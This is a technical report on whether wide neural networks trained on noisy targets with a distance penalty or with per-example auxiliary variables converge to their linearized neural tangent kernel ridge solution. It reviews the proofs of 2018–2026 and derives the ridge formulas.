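# Do trained wide neural networks converge to their linearized kernel model when observations are noisy?

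## The question and the objects it compares

A neural network is a function whose output depends on an input and on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs are close to a set of known targets. Most questions about training are hard to answer exactly because the output depends on the weights in a complicated way. Very wide networks, which have many units in each hidden layer, are easier to analyze. They can fit the data while each weight moves only slightly, and over such short distances the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its weights. Training a linear model on squared error amounts to kernel regression, an older statistical method whose solution can be written as a single formula.

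Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a form of this correspondence for training that drives the training error to zero. That is the wrong goal when the targets are noisy, because the model then reproduces the noise along with the signal. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective, but this changes the path the weights take, which the 2019 proof relied on. The proof therefore does not show whether a wide network with a penalty still ends up where its linear counterpart does.

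### Regression with noisy targets

The data are N pairs of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, with

yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here f* is the unknown function to be recovered, and the εᵢ are independent random errors with mean zero and variance σ². These errors are the observation noise, which can come from limited instrument precision or human labeling mistakes. This noise is separate from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update on a random subset of the data. The theory here mostly concerns updates computed on all N points at once.

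Large networks do not by themselves protect against such errors. *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) starts from the well-known observation that networks with many more weights than training examples can fit any labels, even completely random ones.

### The network and its training

Write f(x, θ) for the output of the network at input x, where θ is the vector of all p weights (biases included). For simplicity the output is a single number. In a fully connected network, each layer takes the vector xˡ from the layer below, multiplies it by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every entry:

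hˡ⁺¹ = (1/√nₗ) Wˡ⁺¹xˡ + bˡ⁺¹,  xˡ⁺¹ = φ(hˡ⁺¹).

Here nₗ is the number of inputs to the layer, and every hidden layer has the same width n. The starting weights θ₀ are independent Gaussian draws whose variance does not depend on n. This is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization, after a matrix defined below. The standard parametrization leaves out the factor 1/√nₗ and instead gives the starting weights a variance proportional to 1/nₗ. At the start, the two versions compute functions with the same distribution, but as n increases, the gradient of the output grows without bound in the standard version and stays at a stable size in the NTK version.

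Without a penalty, the training loss is half the sum of squared errors,

L⁰(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)².

Gradient descent repeats the update θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) with a learning rate η. Gradient flow is the limit as η goes to zero, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −η∇L(θ), with η kept as a fixed constant that sets the time scale. Proofs are usually simpler for gradient flow and then carry over to gradient descent with a small enough learning rate.

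A penalized loss adds the term ½β‖θ − θ_ref‖², where β ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and θ_ref is the point toward which it pulls the weights. This term is called a distance penalty when θ_ref = θ₀ and weight decay when θ_ref = 0. The choice of θ_ref matters a great deal for a wide network.

### The Jacobian, the linearized model and the tangent kernel

Let X stand for the N training inputs together and f(X, θ) for the vector of N outputs. The Jacobian J(θ) is the N × p matrix of derivatives of these outputs with respect to the weights. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the outputs by about JΔθ. The gradient of the squared-error loss is Jᵀ(f(X, θ) − y), so one step of gradient descent changes the outputs by

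Δf ≈ −η JJᵀ (f(X, θ) − y).

In the lecture slides *Infinite Limits and Overparameterization*, Grosse (2021) derives the neural tangent kernel as the N × N matrix JJᵀ. Its entry for two training points is the inner product of the output gradients at those points, and it determines how far a step that corrects the error at one point also moves the output at the other. This relation is exact under gradient flow, but it is hard to solve because J changes as the weights move.

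The linearized model removes this difficulty by freezing the Jacobian at its starting value:

f_lin(x, θ) = f(x, θ₀) + J(x, θ₀)(θ − θ₀).

The linearized model is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights around their initial value θ₀. It is linear in the weights, but as nonlinear in the input x as the network's gradients. When it is trained on its own from θ₀, its kernel stays constant and its whole training path has a closed form.

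A network with one hidden layer, one-dimensional inputs and no biases shows both why the kernel settles down with width and why the linearization improves. Its output is

f(x, θ) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢx),

with the sum running over the n hidden units. The derivative with respect to vᵢ is φ(uᵢx)/√n, and the derivative with respect to uᵢ is vᵢxφ′(uᵢx)/√n. Multiplying the gradients at two inputs x and z and adding up gives the kernel

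Θ̂(x, z) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(uᵢx)φ(uᵢz) + vᵢ²xz φ′(uᵢx)φ′(uᵢz)].

At a random start this is an average of n independent terms with the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a fixed value as n grows. The matrix computed from one random start is the empirical kernel, Θ̂. Its infinite-width limit is the analytic kernel, Θ, which depends on the architecture and the variances of the starting weights but not on the particular draw. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses the same argument to prove convergence for networks with one hidden layer. It uses the standard parametrization, where the kernel grows in proportion to n and must be divided by n to have a finite limit.

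Second derivatives that mix different hidden units are zero, and those within a unit carry a factor 1/√n. If the weight vector moves a fixed distance, the outputs can change by an amount that does not shrink with n, while the Jacobian changes only by order 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. So the linearization is accurate as long as the weights stay within a fixed distance of θ₀ throughout training. The calculation does not guarantee that they do. This has to be proved for each training method, and proving it is most of the work in the convergence theorems.

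### Kernel regression, with and without a ridge term

Let r = y − f(X, θ₀) be the errors that remain to be corrected at the start. Kernel regression predicts, at a new input x′,

f(x′, θ₀) + Θ̂(x′, X) Θ̂(X, X)⁻¹ r,

where Θ̂(x′, X) is the row of kernel values between x′ and the training inputs. Setting x′ to a training input returns its target exactly, noise included, so this is the interpolating solution. A model with more weights than data usually has infinitely many ways to interpolate. The formula picks out the one whose weights lie closest to θ₀.

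Kernel ridge regression adds β to the diagonal of the kernel matrix:

f(x′, θ₀) + Θ̂(x′, X) (Θ̂(X, X) + βI)⁻¹ r.

Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue s, the ridge solution corrects only the fraction s/(s + β) of the starting error. With β = 0.5, it corrects about 95% of the error where s = 10, two thirds where s = 1 and one sixth where s = 0.1. Ridge therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues almost fully and shrinks those with small eigenvalues, which tend to be mostly noise when f* is smooth. Interpolation corrects the whole error along every eigenvector. This requires dividing the component at s = 0.1 by 0.1, so a small error in the targets can produce a large swing between training points. Petersen and Zech show that as β goes to zero, the ridge weights approach the smallest-norm interpolating weights, with a gap of order β.

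A ridge term also makes the scale of the kernel matter. Multiplying the kernel by a constant c leaves the interpolating solution unchanged, since c cancels, but it changes the ridge solution in the same way as dividing β by c. In the standard parametrization, the kernel grows with the width n, so the effect of a fixed β vanishes as the network widens. In the NTK parametrization, the kernel has a finite limit, so a fixed β still regularizes the solution at large width.

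The same formula comes out of Bayesian statistics. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Take one with mean function m and covariance Θ as the prior for f*. Independent noise adds σ² to the variance of each observation and nothing to the covariance between two of them, so the targets have covariance Θ(X, X) + σ²I. As Grosse explains, prediction is then just conditioning in a multivariate Gaussian, and the posterior mean is

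m(x′) + Θ(x′, X) (Θ(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m(X)).

This is kernel ridge regression with β = σ² and with m in place of the starting function f(·, θ₀). Interpolation corresponds to σ² = 0, which assumes that the targets contain no noise. Motivated by this, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization*, seek a loss under which gradient descent on a wide network yields the posterior mean for any chosen noise level and any chosen m. The correspondence applies only to the mean. The variation among networks trained from different random starts does not in general equal the posterior uncertainty of the process.

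### Three questions that are easy to confuse

To see whether a network tracks its own linearized model, we compare training the network with training its Taylor expansion from the same θ₀, on the same data and with the same loss. The linearization gap is how far apart their weights and outputs get during training. Once the data are collected, y is a fixed vector of N numbers, and the theorem of Lee and colleagues applies whether or not those numbers contain errors. Noise matters only indirectly, as a reason to train on a different loss.

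We can use linear algebra to determine whether training the linearized model ends at the ridge solution or the interpolating one. The answer depends on the loss and on when training stops. Training on plain squared error to convergence leads to interpolation, while adding a distance penalty leads to the ridge solution. This answer carries over to the network only if the network tracks its linearized model under the same loss.

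Whether the solution estimates f* well is a separate, statistical question. A network may converge perfectly to a ridge solution that predicts badly, because β is far from the right value or the kernel suits f* poorly. Closeness to the linearized model is also not an advantage in itself. Grosse points out that linearized training still fell short of the best networks, and concludes that real networks are probably more than linear models with random features.

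This report covers only whether the network stays close to its linearized kernel model during training and at the end of it. The quality of the estimate is relevant only where it helps explain why someone would choose one training method over another.

The literature has not always distinguished the trained network from its linearized model. Hu and colleagues showed that a distance penalty takes the linearized model to the ridge solution, and they bounded the error of that solution on clean data. They assumed that the network follows its linearized model under the penalty. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues point out that a proof of this is missing from that paper and from later work that built on the same penalty. Petersen and Zech warn in their textbook that their theorem on the closeness of the two models does not cover ridge regularization.

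### Two errors at finite width

"The network converges to kernel ridge regression" can mean two things, depending on the kernel. A trained network of finite width differs from its own linearized model, which solves the ridge problem with the empirical kernel Θ̂. That solution in turn differs from the ridge solution with the analytic kernel Θ. For a network trained to convergence with a distance penalty, the triangle inequality gives

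|network − ridge with Θ| ≤ |network − ridge with Θ̂| + |ridge with Θ̂ − ridge with Θ|,

where both ridge solutions use the same starting function. The first term on the right is the linearization gap, which builds up during training. The other is already there before the first step, because it reflects the luck of the random draw: two starts give two empirical kernels, and each network stays near its own.

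The errors need not shrink at the same rate. Lee and colleagues measured how far the empirical kernel drifts when networks with three hidden layers are trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. The drift fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the network's width, whereas the distance between the initial empirical kernel and the analytic kernel falls as 1/√n. Quadrupling the width would thus cut the drift to about a quarter, but the distance between the kernels only to about half. This is consistent with their observation that the empirical kernel predicts the training of a finite network better than the analytic kernel does. However, they only measured the 1/n rate, and their proof guarantees only 1/√n for the drift.

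Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that, for training with a penalty, the linearization gap is at most a constant times (log n)ᶜ/√n, where c depends on the architecture. They rely on an earlier convergence theorem, which gives no rate, to pass from the empirical kernel to the analytic one. Together, the two theorems establish the limit, but not how wide a network must be before the analytic kernel describes it well.

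A ridge term limits the error caused by an inaccurate kernel. By a standard matrix identity, the inverses of Θ̂ + βI and Θ + βI on the training points differ by at most ‖Θ̂ − Θ‖/β². Without the ridge term, the product of the two kernel matrices' smallest eigenvalues replaces β², and these eigenvalues can be tiny when training inputs are similar.

The starting function f(·, θ₀) is another source of randomness, separate from both errors. This randomness does not disappear as the network widens, so two infinitely wide networks with identical kernels can still give different predictions after training unless their starting functions are removed or replaced.

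### Notation

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things. Hu and colleagues write n for the number of training examples and N for the number of weights. They write the penalty strength as λ², while Tianyang Hu and colleagues, a different group, write it as μ, up to a constant factor. A 2024 workshop paper by Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek averages the squared errors over the data, whereas the loss above sums them. Multiplying a loss by N, here the number of training examples, does not change where its minimum is, so their coefficient β_N corresponds to β = Nβ_N.

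| Symbol here | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | Units in each hidden layer | |
| N | Training points | n in Hu and colleagues; m in Petersen and Zech |
| p | Weights, biases included | N in Hu and colleagues |
| θ₀ | Starting weights | θ(0) in Hu and colleagues; w₀ in Petersen and Zech |
| Θ̂, Θ | Empirical and analytic tangent kernel | K for JJᵀ in Grosse |
| σ² | Variance of the errors in the targets | |
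| β | Penalty strength and ridge term | λ² in Hu and colleagues; λ in Petersen and Zech; μ, up to a constant, in Tianyang Hu and colleagues; Nβ_N in the 2024 workshop paper |

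## Training without a penalty: the results of 2018 and 2019

The first theorems on training wide networks concern gradient descent on the squared error L⁰, without a penalty. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and showed that it stops changing during training as the width goes to infinity. Lee and colleagues (2019) bounded the gap between a finite-width network and its linearized model throughout training. Almost every step of their proof relies on the training error going to zero, which a penalty prevents.

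### The infinite-width limit

The squared error is a complicated function of the weights but a simple convex function of the outputs, so Jacot and colleagues followed the outputs. Under gradient flow, the outputs on the training set obey

df(X, θₜ)/dt = −η Θ̂ₜ (f(X, θₜ) − y),

where Θ̂ₜ is the empirical kernel computed from the weights at time t. The weights enter this equation only through Θ̂ₜ.

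At the random start, the kernel of a deep network converges in probability to a fixed limit, and a recursion gives this limit layer by layer. Without biases, and with starting weights of variance one, the recursion begins with Θ¹(x, z) = Σ¹(x, z) = xᵀz/n₀, where n₀ is the input dimension. It continues with

Σˡ⁺¹(x, z) = E[φ(u)φ(v)],

Θˡ⁺¹(x, z) = Θˡ(x, z) · E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] + Σˡ⁺¹(x, z),

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σˡ. The added term Σˡ⁺¹ comes from training the top layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it.

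Jacot and colleagues then proved that the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed time interval [0, T]. The proof requires that the size of the training error, integrated over the interval, stays bounded as the width grows. This holds for squared error because gradient flow never increases the error. They also showed that the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the network has at least one hidden layer and φ is Lipschitz and not a polynomial.

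With a constant kernel, the outputs on the training set are

f(X, θₜ) = y + exp(−ηΘt)(f(X, θ₀) − y).

Along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue s, the error shrinks by the factor exp(−ηst) and eventually goes to zero. At new inputs, the function converges to the interpolating solution. Jacot and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the average of this solution over random starts equals kernel ridge regression as the ridge term goes to zero.

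They also trained ReLU networks of depth four for 200 steps to see how much the kernel changes in real networks. The kernel grew noticeably at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. Their theorem requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLU, the function max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. They suspected that the smoothness condition was not necessary.

The 2018 proof sends the layer widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the lowest layer, whereas real networks have layers of comparable width. It also fixes the training time T before the width grows, and finds the end point of training by solving the limiting equation. The theorem therefore does not show that a wide but finite network, trained until it stops changing, ends up near that solution. It also gives no rate of convergence to the limit.

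### The theorem of Lee and colleagues

The 2019 theorem fills in all of this for squared error. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the analytic kernel matrix Θ(X, X). The assumptions are:

- All hidden layers have the same width n. (Fixed ratios between the widths would also do.)
- The training inputs are distinct, and inputs and targets lie in a bounded set.
- The activation φ has a bounded derivative, and the derivative is itself Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in its argument. The function tanh qualifies and ReLU does not.
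- The smallest eigenvalue λ_min is positive.
- The learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Gradient flow needs no such condition.

Write θ̃ₜ for the weights of the linearized model, trained separately from the same start. Then for every input x of length at most 1, with probability arbitrarily close to 1 over the random start,

sup over t ≥ 0 of |f(x, θₜ) − f_lin(x, θ̃ₜ)| = O(1/√n).

Because the supremum is taken over all times, the bound also covers the end of training. The condition on the learning rate can be restrictive when the kernel's eigenvalues are very unequal. If they range from 0.1 to 10, the learning rate must stay below about 0.2, and the proof then guarantees only that the error shrinks by about 0.7% per step.

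Lee and colleagues wrote out the main proof in the standard parametrization, with a learning rate proportional to 1/n for every layer. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues later showed that this rate is too small for the first layer and the biases, whose contribution to the kernel vanishes as n grows. In Petersen and Zech's textbook version of the theorem, which treats a single hidden layer, the limiting kernel is therefore E[φ(u)φ(v)] alone, without the φ′ term that comes from training the first layer. Their theorem is still correct, but it describes a network that trains only its output weights in the limit. In the NTK parametrization, a single learning rate is enough to train every layer.

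### How the proof works

The argument is easiest to follow for gradient flow in the NTK parametrization. Let gₜ = f(X, θₜ) − y be the vector of training errors at time t. If the network is wide enough, three bounds hold with high probability over the random initialization. The initial error satisfies ‖g₀‖ ≤ R₀ for some constant R₀. Within a ball of fixed radius C around θ₀, the Jacobian has norm at most K, and every eigenvalue of the empirical kernel is at least λ_min/3. The radius is C = 3KR₀/λ_min, as explained below.

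The proof begins with the training error. As long as the weights are inside the ball,

d‖gₜ‖²/dt = −2η gₜᵀΘ̂ₜgₜ ≤ −(2/3) ηλ_min ‖gₜ‖²,

and therefore ‖gₜ‖ ≤ R₀ exp(−ηλ_min t/3). The training error decays exponentially.

This decay limits how far the weights can travel. They move at speed η‖J(θₜ)ᵀgₜ‖, which is at most ηK‖gₜ‖. Integrating over time gives

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ ηKR₀ ∫₀ᵗ exp(−ηλ_min u/3) du < 3KR₀/λ_min = C.

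The decay holds only inside the ball, and the weights stay inside the ball only because of the decay, so the proof needs a continuity argument to avoid circularity. Suppose the weights first reach the edge of the ball at time t₁. Both estimates hold up to t₁, so the distance at t₁ is strictly less than C, which contradicts the assumption. The weights therefore never reach the edge.

When the parameters of a wide network move a bounded distance, its Jacobian changes by at most a constant times (log n)ᶜ/√n, where n is the width and the exponent c depends on the architecture. The kernel Θ̂ₜ = J(θₜ)J(θₜ)ᵀ therefore also stays close to its starting value.

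The last step compares the network with the linearized model. Let δₜ be the difference between their outputs on the training set. Subtracting the two equations of motion gives

dδₜ/dt = −ηΘ̂₀δₜ − η(Θ̂ₜ − Θ̂₀)gₜ.

The term with Θ̂₀δₜ shrinks the difference toward zero. The term with gₜ adds to it, but its total contribution over all time is small because it is the product of a small kernel change and a training error that decays exponentially. At a new input x, no term shrinks the difference, so it is the sum of all the small discrepancies since the start. That sum stays finite because the training error decays. Lee and colleagues make the estimate precise with Grönwall's inequality, which turns a bound on how fast a quantity grows into a bound on its size. They show that the gap is at most a constant times R₀²/√n.

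The proof can require a very wide network. One of its conditions is n ≥ (18K³R₀/λ_min²)². With the other constants held fixed, halving λ_min multiplies this width by 16. The proof does not compute K, so it gives no usable number for a particular network. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) describes existing results on trained networks as qualitative and explicit error bounds at finite width as scarce.

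Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, proved a version of this argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers gradient flow for two-layer tanh networks with fixed biases, and shows that ‖gₜ‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel. The only condition on the data is that λ₀ is positive. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) extends the result beyond squared error to unpenalized losses whose Hessian with respect to the outputs is strictly positive definite, under some further conditions. The gap at all times is again at most a constant times (log n)ᶜ/√n.

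### Why the Jacobian barely changes

The proof depends on the following bound. For any fixed radius C there is a width beyond which, with high probability, all θ and θ′ within distance C of θ₀ satisfy

‖J(x, θ) − J(x, θ′)‖ ≤ K (log n)ᶜ/√n · ‖θ − θ′‖.

Lee and colleagues proved a bound of this type in the standard parametrization. Their version for the NTK parametrization has a constant that does not shrink with n, so it would allow the Jacobian to change by a fixed amount over a fixed distance, which is too weak for the rest of the proof. In *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) supplied a bound that does shrink with n. They proved that the norm of the network's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives in the weights, is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, everywhere in a ball of fixed radius. The result covers fully connected, convolutional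 and residual networks with smooth activations.

In the one-hidden-layer example above, second derivatives that mix different units are zero, so the Hessian's norm equals that of its largest block, which shrinks with width. The squared norm of the gradient is a sum over all n units of terms of order 1/n, so it stays at order 1. In deep networks, too, the Hessian's norm depends mainly on the largest influence that any single hidden unit has on the output, while the gradient's norm depends on the combined influence of all the units. The Hessian's norm is therefore small when many units each contribute a little, but the gradient's norm is not.

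A common explanation for the constant kernel is that the weights of a wide network hardly move. Liu and colleagues showed that this is not enough. Each single weight moves by only about 1/√n, but there are so many of them that the Euclidean distance between θ₀ and the trained weights does not shrink with width. It cannot, because

‖θ − θ₀‖ ≥ |f(x, θ₀) − y| / (largest gradient norm)

for any weights θ that fit the target y at x, and neither quantity on the right shrinks. The error of the linearization depends on this Euclidean distance. Zhu ran into the same issue when formalizing the proof: a limit on the largest change in any single weight does not give the expected rate, while a limit on the Euclidean distance does.

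Liu and colleagues also gave a counterexample, in which the output of a wide network f passes through one more nonlinear function ψ. The Hessian of ψ(f) contains the term ψ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, which does not shrink with width, so moving the weights along the same path as before now changes the kernel by a fixed amount. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network generally has a similar effect. The bound therefore depends on the architecture and the random initialization, and it still holds if the loss or the targets change.

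### What noise in the targets changes

The 2019 theorem holds for any fixed vector of targets. Petersen and Zech assume only that each |yᵢ| is below some constant, so a wide enough network would stay close to its linearized model even if the targets were pure noise.

Noise affects the constants, but the network still converges to its linearized model at the same rate. On average, noise adds Nσ² to ‖g₀‖², and the bound on the gap is proportional to R₀², the square of the bound on the starting error. If the starting errors would have a typical size of 1 without noise, and σ is also 1, the noise doubles ‖g₀‖² on average and so roughly doubles the bound on the gap. Since the bound falls as 1/√n, making up for this takes about four times the width.

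The theorem does not cover noisy data in which the same input appears twice with different targets. The kernel matrix then has two identical rows, so λ_min is zero, and no function can fit both targets. This is a minor obstacle, because the sum of the two squared errors equals twice the squared error on the mean target, plus a constant. Replacing the pair with a single input that has the mean target and double weight makes the inputs distinct again.

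What noise really changes is the place where training ends. The interpolating solution is linear in the targets, so it splits into the solution for clean targets f*(X) plus

Θ̂(x′, X) Θ̂(X, X)⁻¹ ε.

This extra term equals ε at the training inputs, and the kernel spreads these errors to other inputs. By time t, training has fitted the same fraction, 1 − exp(−ηst), of the signal and the noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s.

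The theorem still holds for noisy data, but the solution it describes is unwanted because it fits all the noise. Widening the network does not help, since it only brings the network closer to that solution. Reaching a different solution requires stopping training early or changing the loss.

### Where the proof fails once there is a penalty

Suppose that the loss includes the distance penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖². Under gradient flow the weights now follow

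dθₜ/dt = −η [J(θₜ)ᵀgₜ + β(θₜ − θ₀)].

If the weights converge to some θ, the two terms in the brackets must cancel, so J(θ)ᵀg = −β(θ − θ₀). Zero training error would make the left side zero and force θ = θ₀, which is possible only if the network already fitted the data before training. Otherwise, some training error remains for any β > 0. The penalty is meant to leave this error because it keeps the model from fitting the noise.

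Adding a penalty also invalidates the argument in the 2019 proof, which bounds how far the weights move by integrating ηK‖gₜ‖ over time. When ‖gₜ‖ levels off at a positive value, the integral grows in proportion to t, and the bound eventually exceeds any fixed radius. The weights may still slow down and stop because the pull of the penalty cancels the pull of the data, but the bound does not account for this cancellation because it includes only the training error.

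The comparison with the linearized model has the same problem. At a new input, the 2019 argument adds up small discrepancies over all time, and the sum is finite only if the training error goes to zero. The equation for the outputs also gains a term, −ηβJ(x, θₜ)(θₜ − θ₀), which depends directly on the weights, so even a constant kernel would no longer be enough to describe how the network's outputs evolve.

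None of this shows that the network departs from its linearized model when there is a penalty. The Jacobian bound of Liu and colleagues still holds, since it does not depend on the loss. The distance penalty itself also limits how far the weights can move. The penalized loss starts at ½‖g₀‖², because the penalty is zero at θ₀, and gradient flow never increases it. So ½β‖θₜ − θ₀‖² ≤ ½R₀² at all times, and the weights stay within R₀/√β of their starting values. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use the same inequality to show that the training error never exceeds its starting value.

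However, a limit on the distance is weaker than what the old proof provided, because the weights could in principle keep moving inside the ball while the discrepancies add up. A proof for penalized training needs some other quantity that decays to zero, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues eventually used the gradient of the penalized loss.

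## Penalizing distance from the starting weights: the 2019 proposal

Hu and colleagues introduced the distance penalty to this literature in 2019 as a remedy for wrong labels. Their paper, published at ICLR in 2020, also proposed a second method that gives each training example its own trainable variable. Earlier work had linked the distance between trained and starting weights to how well a network predicts on new data, which made that distance a natural choice to penalize. The second method is motivated by the success of early stopping, which suggests that networks fit correct labels sooner than wrong ones. The extra variable might then absorb the error in a label before the network does.

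The paper's main theorem is about the linearized model, for which both methods lead to kernel ridge regression. Hu and colleagues extended the result to the network by assuming, without proof, that a wide enough network stays close to its linearized model while training on the new objectives.

### From the penalized loss to the ridge solution

Let w = θ − θ₀ be the displacement of the weights, J the Jacobian at θ₀ on the training inputs, Θ̂ = JJᵀ, and r = y − f(X, θ₀) the starting errors to be corrected. The penalized loss of the linearized model is

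½‖Jw − r‖² + ½β‖w‖²,

and its gradient is Jᵀ(Jw − r) + βw. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

w = Jᵀa, with a = (r − Jw)/β.

The displacement is therefore a combination of the N output gradients, and the coefficient of each training point is its remaining error divided by β. Putting w = Jᵀa back into the definition of a gives βa = r − Θ̂a, and so

a = (Θ̂ + βI)⁻¹ r.

At a new input x′, the displacement changes the output by J(x′, θ₀)w = Θ̂(x′, X)a. The linearized model thus ends at

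f(x′, θ₀) + Θ̂(x′, X) (Θ̂ + βI)⁻¹ (y − f(X, θ₀)),

which is the ridge solution with the empirical kernel. The formula in the 2019 paper has no f(·, θ₀) in it, because Hu and colleagues set up their networks to start with an output of zero.

Gradient descent finds this point because the loss is strongly convex and so has a single minimum. The loss is strongly convex because its matrix of second derivatives, JᵀJ + βI, has no eigenvalue below β. Let s_max be the largest eigenvalue of Θ̂. The theorem of Hu and colleagues requires a learning rate of at most 1/(s_max + β), and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues later showed that any rate below 2/(s_max + β) is small enough.

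The solution at a finite time takes only a little more work. Starting from θ₀, every update adds a combination of the rows of J, so the displacement keeps the form Jᵀaₜ throughout. Under gradient flow the coefficients obey

daₜ/dt = −η[(Θ̂ + βI)aₜ − r], a₀ = 0.

This is a linear equation with constant coefficients. Solving it, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues did, gives the prediction of the linearized model at time t:

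f(x′, θ₀) + Θ̂(x′, X) [I − exp(−η(Θ̂ + βI)t)] (Θ̂ + βI)⁻¹ r.

For gradient descent, the matrix power (I − η(Θ̂ + βI))ᵗ takes the place of the exponential, with t counting steps.

Along an eigenvector of Θ̂ with eigenvalue s, the model has by time t corrected the fraction

s/(s + β) · [1 − exp(−η(s + β)t)]

of the starting error. The penalty lowers the level at which the correction stops and also shortens the time it takes to get there. With β = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the model corrects only one sixth of the error but approaches that level at six times the rate. Very early in training the fraction is about ηst for any β, so at first the penalty makes almost no difference.

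### A trainable variable for each training point

The second method has no penalty term. It adds a variable bᵢ for each training point and minimizes

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) + √β bᵢ − yᵢ)².

The auxiliary variables start at zero and train along with the weights. After training, the user discards them and predicts with f alone.

Let e be the vector of errors f(X, θ) + √β b − y. The gradient is Jᵀe for the weights and √β e for the auxiliary variables. Both w and b start at zero and add up the same sequence of errors, so in the linearized model w = Jᵀb/√β after every step. The gradient for the weights then becomes

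Jᵀ(Jw − r) + √β Jᵀb = Jᵀ(Jw − r) + βw,

which is the gradient of the loss with the distance penalty. The weights therefore take the same path under both methods, step for step and at any learning rate. If training converges, √β bᵢ equals the part of target i that the ridge solution leaves unfitted.

There is another way to see why a model that fits its targets exactly can produce a ridge solution. The enlarged model has infinitely many exact fits, since any w will do if b makes up the difference. Gradient descent from zero picks the fit with the smallest ‖w‖² + ‖b‖². For an exact fit √β b = r − Jw, so multiplying this sum by ½β gives

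½β‖w‖² + ½‖r − Jw‖²,

and this is the penalized loss again. Ridge regression in the original model is the same thing as smallest-norm interpolation in the enlarged one.

The two methods still get their regularization from different sources. The distance penalty is part of the objective, and in the linearized model gradient descent reaches the same minimum from any starting point. The auxiliary variables regularize only because they start at zero and gradient descent then converges to the exact fit nearest the starting point, so starting them elsewhere would change the result.

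### How much of this the unpenalized proof covers

A network with auxiliary variables can reach zero training error, as the 2019 proof for unpenalized training requires, so that proof may already cover the second method. Lee and colleagues remark that their convergence result extends to other models if the Jacobian is locally Lipschitz and the empirical kernel converges to a positive definite limit.

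The enlarged model meets both conditions. Its Jacobian on the training set is J(θ) with the constant block √β I beside it, so it changes no faster than before. Its kernel is J(θ)J(θ)ᵀ + βI, which tends to Θ + βI. Under gradient flow the errors obey

deₜ/dt = −η (J(θₜ)J(θₜ)ᵀ + βI) eₜ.

The matrix J(θₜ)J(θₜ)ᵀ has no negative eigenvalues for any weights, so ‖eₜ‖ ≤ R₀ exp(−ηβt), where R₀ bounds the starting error. As long as the weights stay in a region where the Jacobian's norm is at most K, they travel less than KR₀/β in total. A wide enough network satisfies the Jacobian bound in a ball of that radius around the starting weights, so the weights never leave the ball, and the earlier argument comparing the network with the linearized model still applies.

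The argument is easier than the original in one respect, because Θ itself need not be positive definite. The data may contain the same input twice with different targets, since each copy has its own auxiliary variable.

The theorem doesn't apply directly, for two reasons. First, a new input has no auxiliary variable, so the prediction there needs a separate estimate. That estimate works because f(x′, θₜ) changes at the rate −ηJ(x′, θₜ)J(θₜ)ᵀeₜ, which decays along with eₜ. Second, the main proof of Lee and colleagues uses a learning rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, and at that rate the auxiliary variables would barely move unless β grew with n. The NTK parametrization avoids this problem. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) states its results in that parametrization, for any parametric model with the required Jacobian bounds and a Gaussian limit for the starting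 outputs. Auxiliary variables that start at zero don't change those outputs.

So the method with auxiliary variables was within reach of a proof in 2019. The distance penalty was not, even though the two methods coincide in the linearized model. That identity needs a constant Jacobian. In a real network trained with auxiliary variables,

√β J(θₜ)ᵀbₜ = β(θₜ − θ₀) + ηβ ∫₀ᵗ (J(θᵤ) − J(θₜ))ᵀ eᵤ du.

The last term is small in a wide network, so at each moment the weights follow the gradient of the distance-penalized loss with a small disturbance. A network trained on the penalized loss itself, with no disturbance, must end up in nearly the same place only if something keeps pulling the two paths back together. The proof of 2025 and 2026 had to show that this happens.

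### How far the weights travel

The accuracy of the linearization depends on how far the weights are from θ₀, so it helps to know how much of that distance is due to noise. From w = Jᵀa, the squared distance at the ridge solution is

‖w‖² = aᵀΘ̂a = Σᵢ sᵢrᵢ²/(sᵢ + β)²,

where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of Θ̂ and rᵢ is the component of r along the i-th eigenvector. Each rᵢ is the sum of a noise-free part and a component of the noise ε. The noise has mean zero and variance σ² in every direction, and it is independent of the starting weights, so the cross terms average out. In expectation, noise adds

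σ² Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + β)²

to the squared distance. Without a penalty this is σ² Σᵢ 1/sᵢ, which small eigenvalues can make enormous. An eigenvalue of 0.001 contributes 1,000σ² on its own, but with β = 0.1 it contributes less than 0.1σ².

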